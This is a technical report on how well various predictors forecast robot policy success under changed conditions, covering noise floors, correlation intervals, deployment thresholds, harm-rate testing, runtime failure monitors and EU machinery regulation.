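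Cowling built a baseline for held-out error from the number of demonstrations alone. For SmolVLA, held-out error had a rank correlation of −0.68 with success, but the number of demonstrations alone would produce about −0.62. An engineer could build a stricter baseline for factors in the same way, giving all coloured lights one success rate, all added objects another, and so on, then check whether the predictor's correlation exceeds the baseline's.

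Researchers neglect human guesses more than any other baseline. Majumdar and colleagues suggest that people could easily misjudge the table height, but didn't ask anyone to make predictions.

A person's crude guess could still score well. Suppose the hybrid policy's measured ranking followed three groups exactly, with the added objects and the person doing the least harm, the coloured lights and tables more, and the table height the most. Someone who ordered the groups correctly but the factors within each group at random would get an average Spearman correlation of 0.81. RoboART's correlation for this policy was 0.78, which is little evidence that it can predict which colour of light will do the most harm. Getting the groups right is still useful, though, and people may well misplace the table height.

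### The noise floor

Majumdar and colleagues describe average errors of up to 19 points as roughly within the noise of 20 trials. They don't show a calculation, and the one below is not theirs.

Suppose that a predictor is perfect, so that its chance of flagging an image under some factor equals the policy's true failure rate. The predicted rate still varies because it comes from $N$ images, and the measured rate varies because it comes from $n$ trials. For a true success rate $R$, the average gap between them is about

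$$\sqrt{\frac{2}{\pi}}\ \sqrt{R(1-R)\left(\frac1n+\frac1N\right)} .$$

When the true success rate is 50%, the rate measured over 20 trials is off by about 9 points on average. Adding the noise from 100 edited images brings the average gap between the predicted and measured rates to about 10 points. The gap is largest at 50% and falls to about 8 points at 20% or 80%, and about 6 at 10% or 90%. These figures assume that the trials and images are independent, that the errors are roughly bell-shaped, and that the baseline and threshold are exactly right.

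With success rates near 50%, trial noise alone would usually give a perfect predictor an average error of 6 to 14 points over twelve factors. The predictor's 10-point error on the hybrid policy is therefore consistent with trial noise. Its 19-point error on the vanilla policy is about twice what trial noise typically produces, and such noise would almost never cause an error that large. If the noise is independent of the predictor's real errors, removing it leaves about 16 points of real error.

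Chance error in the baseline would have to be large to explain an average error of 19 points instead of 10. Each policy's nominal rate came from 30 trials, so its standard error is about 9 points. An error in that rate can push many predictions in the same direction, but to raise the average error that much, it would have to shift all twelve by about 18 points, or two standard errors. A shift that large would also produce a large bias, which is one reason to report bias.

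The hybrid's result doesn't show that its predictions were perfect, either. If a predictor's real errors averaged 10 points, this test would typically measure an average error of about 14, and would measure 10 or less roughly one time in ten. The choice of settings makes a lucky result more likely.

Extra trials lower the floor only if the predictor's own sampling noise is also small. With 80 trials per factor and 100 images, the floor is still 6 points. Some noise may remain no matter how many trials are run. When Liao and colleagues fitted surrogate models to increasing numbers of hardware trials, the prediction error levelled off above zero for every method. They suggest that inconsistent scoring and randomness in the policy's behaviour may be partly responsible.

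### How little twelve factors say about ranking

A rank correlation over $m$ factors has an approximate 95% interval of

$$\tanh\!\left(\operatorname{artanh}\rho\ \pm\ 1.96\sqrt{\frac{1.06}{m-3}}\right).$$

The function artanh stretches the scale near 1, where correlations have little room to vary, and tanh converts the result back. With twelve factors, the interval for a Spearman correlation of 0.8 runs from about 0.4 to 0.9, and for 0.7 it runs from about 0.2 to 0.9. These intervals are also calculated from the published scores. The calculation assumes that all the factors are independent, even the three coloured lights, so the real uncertainty is probably larger.

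Both intervals lie above zero, so RoboART's rankings are very likely better than chance. The intervals overlap almost entirely, so there is no good evidence that it ranks factors better for one policy than for the other. When each policy uses the other's settings, the correlations are 0.56 and 0.52, and both intervals extend slightly below zero. For a correlation of 0.8, raising the lower end of the interval to 0.7 would take about 80 factors, far more than anyone has tested.

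The same approach gives rough intervals for Pearson correlations, with 1 in place of 1.06. *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator* reports a correlation of 0.86 over four kinds of change, which gives an interval from about −0.6 to 1. Tu and colleagues' correlation of 0.983 over six policies gives an interval from 0.85 to nearly 1. The approximation is poor with so few points, but it's good enough to show that the first correlation is almost uninformative by itself.

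A correlation also depends on how widely the true success rates are spread. If their standard deviation is 25 points and each is measured with 20 trials, a perfect predictor would have a correlation of about 0.9 with the measured rates. If the standard deviation is 5 points, the correlation would be about 0.4, because most of the measured differences are noise. *PlayWorld* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.88 between a world model's predictions and real success, with 20 real trials per policy, for policies whose success rates covered a wide range. The correlation of 0.05 in *AnyRank* came from policies whose success rates were all within 11 points of one another. The two world models may differ in quality, but these correlations alone don't show by how much.

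Likewise, if a list of factors mixes harmless changes with one that nearly stops the robot, any predictor that can tell the extremes apart will show a high correlation. It also helps to report the correlation, or better, the average error, for only the factors under which measured success is near the level the deployment requires.

### Other ways to get a flattering result

When a test covers only a few policies, a predictor can rank them correctly, or in reverse, by chance. *The Great March 100* (2026), a set of 100 real-robot tasks, reports that models with lower action error succeeded more often, the opposite of what Cowling found. It compares only three models, which would fall into the right order by chance one time in six. Cowling's reversed ranking covers five configurations. If error and success were unrelated, a reversal at least that strong would occur about 4% of the time, so it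 isn't conclusive by itself either.

*MANIGUARD* (2026), a safety benchmark that pairs a physics simulator with a real arm, has the same limitation. In a cluttered scene under nominal conditions, three policies succeeded in 24, 23 and 10 of 30 simulated runs and in 26, 20 and 4 of 30 real ones. The simulated and real results rank the policies in the same order. The average gap between simulated and real success rates is 12 percentage points, but noise alone would produce about 9, so this comparison is weak evidence of the simulator's accuracy. The design is still good because it repeats the comparison with a recoloured target object and with relocated objects.

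A correlation calculated across different kinds of policy can hide an opposite correlation within one kind. Huang and colleagues, who developed Critical Interval MSE, found a rank correlation of −0.61 between plain action error and success over all 27 policies. The correlation was a perfect −1 among policies that differed only in training time, but +0.90 among those that differed only in the amount of training data, where the policies with the lowest error tended to succeed least. The pooled figure would therefore mislead anyone trying to decide whether more data had helped.

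Results from a single robot or test setting can also be misleading. Li and colleagues found that Ctrl-World overestimated success by about 5 points in a physics simulator. But *Physical AI* describes Ctrl-World as underestimating success on real robots because of errors in contact and motion. Applying the correction from one setting to the other would have made the predictions worse.

The name of a factor doesn't specify how much a test changed it. Liao and colleagues found that their policy was most sensitive to object position, then to the camera, and least to table height, but they had moved the objects by about 6 inches, the camera by about 2.5 feet and the table by only one inch. They warn that smaller movements of the objects could have led to the opposite conclusion about position. In RoboART's test, table height reduced performance the most. The two results don't conflict, because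 the policies and movements were different, but a predictor that learned from the first test that table height has little effect would fail on the second.

The list of factors may also leave out whatever the predictor can't represent, which for RoboART means any change that doesn't show in an image. In an invented example, a predictor has an average error of 10 points over twelve visible factors, and a real site adds three invisible ones, such as a worn gripper, that each lower performance by 40 points. Counting the missing predictions as "no drop" raises the average error to 16 points. One safeguard is to have someone who knows the site, but not the predictor, write the list.

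### Bias and worst error

A report on a predictor should give the average signed error, $\frac1m\sum_i(\hat R_i-R_i)$, and the largest single error alongside the correlation. The signed error is positive when the predictor is too optimistic, and it is the quantity that a small test measures best. With twelve factors, 20 trials, 100 images and a correct baseline, noise in the trials and images shifts it by at most about 7 points either way in 95% of tests.

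The largest error needs more care because noise alone can easily push it above 20 points. Before attributing that error to the predictor, an engineer can repeat the trials for the factor that produced it, and should then judge the factor by the new trials alone. Including the original trials would keep the noise that made the factor stand out.

Li and colleagues come close to this standard for DreamTrue. They report its bias, average error and fitted line as well as a Spearman correlation of 0.94, but they compare it only with a physics simulator.

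A predictor with a high rank correlation can also make large ranking mistakes. On one real task, moving an apple into a bowl, Kim and colleagues report a Spearman correlation of 0.83 for RACE but an MMRV of 0.23, which means the worst ranking mistake for each checkpoint averaged 23 percentage points of success rate. In their simulations, where the average correlation was also 0.83, RACE ranked the best of the 12 checkpoints first in 44% of training runs and in the top three in 75%.

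*Showing Your Offline Reinforcement Learning Work* (2021) makes a related point with two rankings of policies. One has a Spearman correlation of 0.76 and the other −0.02, but the second is usually preferable because it leads to the best policy with fewer real runs. Similarly, a predictor used for deployment should put the most damaging factors near the top of the list. The engineer will then test those first, and mistakes in ranking the harmless factors will matter little.

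### No independent comparison

The table lists the main families of predictor with the best result reported for each.

| Predictor | Input | Shift tested | Hardware test | Best reported score | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Embedding distance (RoboART) | Edited first images | Lighting, table colour and height, added objects, a person | Over 500 trials | Spearman 0.8, average error 10 points | Covers only the first moment of a run |
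| Error on held-out demonstrations (Critical Interval MSE) | Demonstrations in the new condition | Object layout, background, unseen tasks, in simulation | Four tasks | Spearman −0.88 with moved objects | Needs the new condition set up |
| Error on successful runs (RACE) | Recorded successful runs | None | 1,800 trials | Spearman 0.83, in simulation | Only ranks checkpoints |
| Value from logged runs (RoboFQE) | Logs with outcomes, starting images | One new simulated environment | Three policies, no shift | Relative error 7.5% | Unreliable for behaviour absent from the logs |
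| Confidence before a run (VLAConf) | Policy activations, runs with known outcomes | Objects, positions, lighting, background, in simulation | Three tasks | Brier score 0.241, against 0.246 for the average rate | Adds almost nothing before the robot moves |
| Physics simulator (Colosseum V2) | Simulated scene | Six changed conditions | 700 trials | $R^2$ of 0.49, average gap 12.3 points | Each scene takes work to build |
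| Video model with the policy in the loop (Veo) | Edited first images | Tablecloth, small and large toys, new object | Over 1,600 trials, many of them nominal | Pearson 0.86, MMRV 0.06 | Predicted rates too low |
| Video model with recorded actions (HF-WM) | First image and actions of a completed run | No controlled shift | 540 trials | Pearson 0.983 | Needs a completed run |
| Surrogate model | Factor settings and earlier trials | Object position, camera, table height | 2,331 trials | 20 to 40 fewer trials out of 100 | Can't predict an untested factor |

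The scores don't show which predictor is best, because they come from different robots, policies and shifts, and some compare conditions while others compare policies. No independent study appears to have tested two of these families on the same policy under the same shifts and checked both against hardware. The closest thing to an independent check is Cowling's study of held-out error, which covers only one task and one family of predictor.

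Kim and colleagues compare four scores, including their own, RACE, on the same checkpoints, but all four use recorded runs. No score was best in every case. When the recordings were demonstrations, plain validation loss had a correlation of 0.97 on a drawer-clearing task and RACE had 0.64. The results also seem to contain a copying error, because when the recordings are policy runs, RACE's six scores on that task and on a can-sorting task are identical to three decimals.

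Google DeepMind developed both RoboART and the Veo simulator, and the two papers share authors. The Veo paper describes RoboART as a heuristic that uses only first frames, but doesn't test it on the scenes used to test the simulator. Comparing the two methods on those scenes might need few new hardware trials, because RoboART could make its predictions from the edited images the Veo study produced, and the real outcomes already exist.

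## Deciding whether to deploy

An engineer usually has to decide where a robot may work long before anyone knows which predictor is best. For each condition, the engineer needs to set a minimum success rate that makes the robot worth using there and a separate limit on how often it may hurt someone or damage something. A predicted success rate is relevant only to the first requirement. The engineer can use it to exclude a condition, decide which hardware tests to run first, or choose where to collect more training data. Using it to approve a condition without testing is much riskier.

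### The chance of falling short

Suppose a job requires 80% success and a predictor outputs 90% for the lighting on site (both numbers are invented). If prediction errors are unbiased and follow a bell curve, the chance that the true rate is too low is

$$\Pr(R_f<R_{\text{req}})=\Phi\!\left(\frac{R_{\text{req}}-\hat R_f}{e\sqrt{\pi/2}}\right),$$

where $R_{\text{req}}$ is the required rate, $e$ is the predictor's mean absolute error and $\Phi$ is the normal distribution function. The factor $\sqrt{\pi/2}$, about 1.25, converts the mean absolute error into a standard deviation. RoboART's average errors for its two policies were 10 and 19 points. With the smaller error, the chance of falling short is about 21%, and with the larger one it is about 34%. The table repeats the calculation for other predictions.

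| Predicted success | Chance of falling short of 80%, average error 10 points | Chance of falling short of 80%, average error 19 points |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 6% | 20% |
| 90% | 21% | 34% |
| 80% | 50% | 50% |
| 60% | 94% | 80% |
| 40% | over 99% | 95% |
| 10% | over 99% | over 99% |

A predictor this accurate is much more useful for ruling conditions out than for approving them. When the prediction is 40%, a shortfall is at least 95% likely with either error. But even the highest possible prediction leaves at least a 5% risk of a shortfall.

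Part of each published error comes from noise in the trials that measured it, so these risks are somewhat too high. Removing the noise from the 19-point error left about 16 points. For a prediction of 90%, that lowers the risk from 34% to 31%. Noise could explain most of the 10-point error. If that predictor's real error were 5 points, the risk would be 6%, but twelve conditions are too few to establish that the error is that small.

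The bell curve, by contrast, understates the risk because it allows success rates above 100%. When the predicted success rate is 90%, excluding those impossible values raises the estimated risk from 21% to 27% with the smaller error, and from 34% to 51% with the larger one.

### Why the best predictions disappoint

The calculation also assumes that a prediction of 90% is as likely to be too low as too high. That is no longer true if the engineer picks the conditions with the highest predictions from a long list. A condition can rank near the top because the policy does well there or because the predictor happened to overestimate it, so the highest predictions include more than their share of overestimates. If the true rate were 70% in each of twenty conditions, and the average error were 10 points, the highest prediction would typically be about 93%.

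Conditions usually differ, of course. Suppose that the true rates on the list have an average $\mu$ of 70% and a standard deviation $s$ of 15 points (also invented), and that the prediction errors have a standard deviation $\sigma$. Among conditions with the prediction $\hat R$, the average true rate is

$$\mu+\frac{s^2}{s^2+\sigma^2}\,(\hat R-\mu).$$

With RoboART's smaller error, conditions predicted at 90% have an average true rate of 82%, and 43% fall short of the required 80%. With the larger error, the average true rate is 76%, and 63% fall short.

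New hardware trials in the chosen conditions solve this problem, as long as the engineer judges each condition by those trials alone.

### Confirming the remaining conditions

A lower bound on the success rate, such as the one Vincent and colleagues revived, can show whether a condition meets the requirement. The table uses the slightly more cautious Clopper–Pearson bound to show how many failures still allow a claim of at least 80% success with 95% confidence. It also gives the chance that a policy with a true success rate of 90% passes this test.

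| Trials | Failures allowed | Chance of passing with a true rate of 90% |
|---|---|---|
| 14 | 0 | 23% |
| 30 | 2 | 41% |
| 100 | 13 | 88% |

A short test will therefore usually reject a policy that is good enough. At the pace RoboDojo reported, 100 trials of one condition take a little under two hours after setup. A team can run that many trials for a handful of conditions but not for several hundred, so a predictor that shortens the list of conditions to test is helpful.

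Testing more conditions makes it more likely that at least one passes by chance. If ten conditions all have true success rates just below 80%, the chance that at least one passes can be as high as 40%. Raising the confidence level for each test to 99.5% keeps that chance below 5%.

Testers can also use the predictions to decide what to test first. If the site can't avoid certain conditions, it makes sense to start with the least promising of them, because a clear failure there rules out deployment without testing the others. Majumdar and colleagues suggest repeating the prediction in rounds, each time adding factors similar to those that looked worst in the previous round. If blue light looks bad, for example, the next round could include purple light or a dimmer blue.

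### Choosing where to collect data

The best-supported use of these predictions is choosing where to collect more training data. Majumdar and colleagues also propose using them to decide where to deploy a policy and which of several policies to deploy, but they report a hardware result only for data collection.

RoboART predicted that the hybrid policy's performance would drop most under blue light, with a blue table surface and at the new table height. The researchers collected about an hour of demonstrations, roughly 100, in each of these conditions. They then trained the policy further on old and new data, with the new demonstrations making up 20% of each batch. The success rate rose to between two and seven times its earlier level in the three conditions, and to between two and five times under the other lighting and table colours, where they had collected no new data. It also improved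 in nominal conditions.

Such multiples can make small gains look impressive. A policy that improves from 10% to 20% has doubled its success rate, and even a sevenfold improvement from 10% gives only 70%, too low for a job that requires 80%.

The experiment also lacks a comparison with other ways of using the same three hours. Majumdar and colleagues don't report training another copy of the policy on demonstrations from randomly chosen conditions, or on more demonstrations from nominal conditions. The gains under colours that the new data didn't cover suggest that many kinds of varied data would have helped. In one of Zha and colleagues' simulated tasks, spreading new demonstrations equally over all the factors worked slightly better than choosing them by embedding similarity. The experiment shows that data from the conditions where the policy was predicted to do worst are useful, but not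 that they are more useful than other data.

A wrong prediction does little damage here, however. The team spends an hour collecting demonstrations it needed less than some others, but the policy still trains on more varied data.

### Why success is not safety

A success rate counts missing an object and hitting someone's hand as one failure each. Suppose two policies each succeed in 90 of 100 attempts, but one misses the object ten times, while the other misses it nine times and hits someone's hand once. A predictor of success rates should give both the same score, though only the first may be fit to work near people. A small drop in success rate can also hide danger, as it did in the test that researchers halted in *When Absolute State Fails*.

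Checking the limit on harm therefore requires a separate count of harmful events. Suppose the limit is 1% of attempts. If the true rate were exactly 1%, the chance of seeing no harm in $n$ independent trials would be $0.99^n$, which first falls below 5% at $n=299$. So showing with 95% confidence that the rate is below 1% takes 299 trials if no harmful events occur, or 473 if one does. For a limit of 0.1%, it takes 2,995 trials with no harmful events.

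At RoboDojo's pace, 299 trials take five to six hours for each condition. The result is also compatible with frequent harm. A robot that makes 500 attempts a day and causes harm in just under 1% of them would cause harm nearly five times a day. If the possible harm is an injury, no one should run the trials with a person within reach of the arm.

### Looking for hazards in generated video

Researchers can look for such behaviour in a simulator without exposing anyone to it. *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator* generated scenes containing hazards, each with a request to the robot, and ran its policy in the resulting videos. A language model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, selected the scenes. Each had to contain a danger that could be recognised only from the image and the request together. The scene also had to either leave something unclear, such as which bottle the user meant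 or where it was safe to grasp a knife, or include a person whom a wrong movement could injure.

The researchers were looking for cases where the danger depends on how the robot moves, so they left out requests that are plainly unsafe, such as pouring bleach over an electronic device. A filter can reject those without running the policy.

In one video, the instruction was "Quick, grab the red block!" and the gripper touched a person's hand on its way to the block. In another, the robot's task was to close a laptop, and it closed it with a pair of scissors still inside, which could break the screen. The researchers recreated these scenes with real props and observed the same unsafe behaviour on the physical robot. A test that scored only whether the laptop was closed would have counted the second run as a success, so harm can occur in runs scored as successes as well as in failures.

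These tests find hazards but don't measure how often they occur. The paper doesn't report how many scenes the team generated, what share of them led to unsafe behaviour, or how often a simulated hazard failed to appear on hardware. Even with those numbers, the harm rate on site would depend on how often each dangerous situation arises there:

$$h=\sum_i q_i\,c_i ,$$

where $q_i$ is the share of attempts in which situation $i$ arises and $c_i$ is the chance that the policy then causes harm. If a hand is near the object in 2% of attempts and the gripper touches it in 30% of those (invented numbers), this one situation causes contact in 0.6% of all attempts. The first number has to come from observing the site.

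One confirmed example of the gripper touching a hand is reason enough to keep hands out of its reach, even if nobody knows how often it would happen. A generated video that shows no harm does not establish that the policy is safe, because each run lasts only eight seconds and the video model simulates contact poorly.

### Limits on the site

Holding a factor fixed is often easier than making the policy handle changes in it. If trials confirm that a new table height ruins performance, someone can bolt the table down at the height used in training. Staff or software should be able to check before each run that every limit is met. Table height, camera position and the list of permitted objects are easy to check. For lighting, staff can compare the camera's images with the training images, as Cowling recommends.

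Even when the predicted success rate is 95%, the people who work around the robot need protection that doesn't depend on the policy, such as a barrier or a sensor that stops the arm when someone comes close.

Such limits will never cover everything. Agia (2026), in *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies*, argues that a robot in an ordinary home or shop will inevitably meet situations where it behaves unreliably, however much data it was trained on. He also points out that designers may be unable to anticipate some of these failures, and the conditions that cause such failures won't be on anyone's list of factors. A monitor can watch each run and raise an alarm in those cases.

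### Warnings during a run

*Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* introduces FIPER, a monitor that raises an alarm only when two scores, each summed over recent steps, both exceed their thresholds. The first score measures how unfamiliar an observation is. A small network is trained to match a fixed random network's outputs on observations from successful runs, and the gap between the two networks' outputs tends to grow when an observation is unlike those. For the second score, FIPER samples many possible movements from the policy and measures how scattered they are. This score allows for a few distinct choices, because a policy that could go either left or right around an obstacle isn't necessarily about to fail.

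Across three simulated and two real tasks, the version with the best overall score caught 91% of failures, on average about 30% of the way into the time allowed for a run. It also raised false alarms in 35% of successful runs. A stricter threshold reduced false alarms to 16%, but it caught only 72% of failures and caught them later, at 47% of the time allowed. A more sensitive version, which needs only one of the two signs to raise an alarm, caught 93% of failures at 20% of the time allowed, with false alarms in 57% of successful runs. The paper suggests this kind of version for cases where a failure could endanger people.

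The table applies these rates to 1,000 attempts by a hypothetical policy that succeeds 90% of the time, assuming every alarm ends the attempt.

| Monitor | Failures caught | Failures missed | Successes interrupted | Successes completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 100 | 0 | 900 |
| FIPER, best overall score | 91 | 9 | 315 | 585 |
| FIPER, stricter threshold | 72 | 28 | 144 | 756 |
| FIPER, either sign is enough | 93 | 7 | 513 | 387 |

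All three versions reduce completed successes to below 80% of attempts, so a policy that met the requirement without the monitor no longer meets it with the monitor. A person who can quickly check an alarm and let the robot continue would recover many of the interrupted runs, but in the second row that person would have to check about 400 alarms, more than three quarters of them false.

FIPER's thresholds can have a conformal guarantee, but it limits only false alarms in successful runs under familiar conditions, not missed failures. The guarantee also doesn't apply to the type of threshold behind the 91% figure. The type of threshold and the number of recent steps were chosen by their results on the same five tasks, so performance is likely to be somewhat worse for a new user.

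*SAFE* (2025) describes a monitor for vision-language-action models, which may constantly face new tasks. The researchers trained a small network on the policy's internal activations during successful and failed runs of several tasks, then tested it on other tasks. On unseen tasks in simulation, the better of its two versions had an average AUC of 0.78, compared with 0.74 for the best distance-based method. The researchers also tested the monitor on a real arm, with 30 successful and 30 failed runs for each of 13 tasks.

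You can't tell from an AUC how many failures an alarm will miss. As a rough illustration, if the scores of failed and successful runs followed bell curves of equal width, a monitor with an AUC of 0.78 could catch 91% of failures only by raising false alarms in about 60% of successful runs. The AUC here is also based on the highest score in the whole run, so recognising a failure after it has happened still improves a monitor's AUC. Separate timing tests suggest that SAFE can often warn early in a run, sometimes before a person would say that the policy had failed.

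Agia reports a higher detection rate for Sentinel, which has two parts. One checks whether the policy's successive plans agree, and the other uses a vision-language model to watch the video for a lack of progress. Sentinel caught more than 97% of the failures of diffusion policies in simulated and real tasks. The false-alarm rate matters too, since a monitor that always raises an alarm catches every failure. FIPER's tests included only the first part of Sentinel, without the vision-language model. It averaged 68% balanced accuracy (the average of the share of failures caught and the share of successes that raised no alarm), compared with 78% for FIPER.

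An older method sets separate limits on missed failures and false alarms, and lets a designer give missed failures more weight. Farid, Snyder and colleagues (2022), in *Failure Prediction with Statistical Guarantees for Vision-Based Robot Control*, used it to train a monitor to stop a drone before it hit an obstacle. They explain that a single accuracy figure is a bad target when failures are rare. In their example, 12.5% of runs fail, so the most accurate rule is to predict success every time, which is right 87.5% of the time but misses every failure.

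In 30 flights with the real drone, the monitor caught all 11 crashes that would have happened and raised three false alarms. With only 11 crashes, the true miss rate could be as high as 24% at 95% confidence. The guarantees required 20,000 simulated environments, half to prepare the monitor and half to calculate the limits. They hold only for new environments drawn from the same source, so they don't cover a new kind of site. These requirements are hard to meet for a real arm.

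Farid and colleagues also point out that a conformal guarantee is an average over all the calibration sets someone might have collected, so a particular monitor can do worse. Suppose an engineer sets an alarm threshold at the highest score seen in ten successful runs, the number FIPER used for each of its real tasks. On average, about 9% of later successes will exceed the threshold, but roughly one in nine such thresholds will produce false alarms in more than 20% of successes.

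These monitors don't replace the limit on harm, because they are mostly trained on task success or designed to predict it. An alarm for task failure may not go off when a robot closes a laptop on a pair of scissors, if that still counts as success. An alarm also has to come early enough for the robot to stop. The drone needed about half a second to stop, so its monitor had to predict a crash at least ten camera images ahead. FIPER's average warning time doesn't show whether a robot arm would stop before it reached a person's hand.

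### What European law asks for

The European Union's new Machinery Regulation replaces the 2006 Machinery Directive from 20 January 2027. According to Gowling WLG's *UK Machinery Legislation* (2026), a machine whose behaviour evolves through learning must always stay within defined safety limits, and a notified body (an independent body approved for the purpose) must certify a machine if machine learning performs a safety function. The law firm reads the certification rule as covering all such machines.

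Much therefore depends on what counts as a safety function. An amendment to the EU's AI Act, in force since 27 July 2026, clarifies the related term "safety component". According to Mondaq's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter Into Force*, the term covers components meant to prevent or reduce risks to people or property, and AI systems whose failure could endanger health and safety. It excludes AI used only for purposes such as automation, convenience or quality control. A policy that sorts parcels behind a fence looks like automation, but a learned monitor that has to stop the arm before it hits someone is much more likely to be a safety component. A manufacturer who relies on such a monitor instead of a fence may therefore need outside certification as well as better evidence.

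The same amendment removed machinery from the part of the AI Act whose requirements for high-risk systems apply directly. The European Commission must now write the relevant requirements into the Machinery Regulation, to apply from 2 August 2028. Eurogip's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* concludes that, in principle, manufacturers won't need a separate assessment under the AI Act.

The opinion article *Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe’s Workers*, published by Social Europe, objects that this leaves workers without equivalent legal protection until then. It gives the example of a forklift whose AI braking system fails to recognise a person and leaves no record of why. It also says the Machinery Regulation has no equivalent to the AI Act's obligations on matters such as data governance and cybersecurity. That claim is partly too strong, since Gowling WLG describes new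 cybersecurity requirements in the Regulation as well as the rules on machine learning. But the concern about the gap is reasonable, because although manufacturers may follow standards written for the AI Act in the meantime, a standard can't create a duty that the law doesn't contain.

Manufacturers still have to assess the risks during this period. Taylor Wessing (2026), another law firm, advises them to base the assessment on current technical standards until harmonised ones appear, and to take account of current science and technology to avoid liability. Predicted drops could help show which foreseeable changes a manufacturer considered and why it tested some on hardware. Neither law firm mentions a required success rate or number of trials, so manufacturers will probably have to choose and defend their own.
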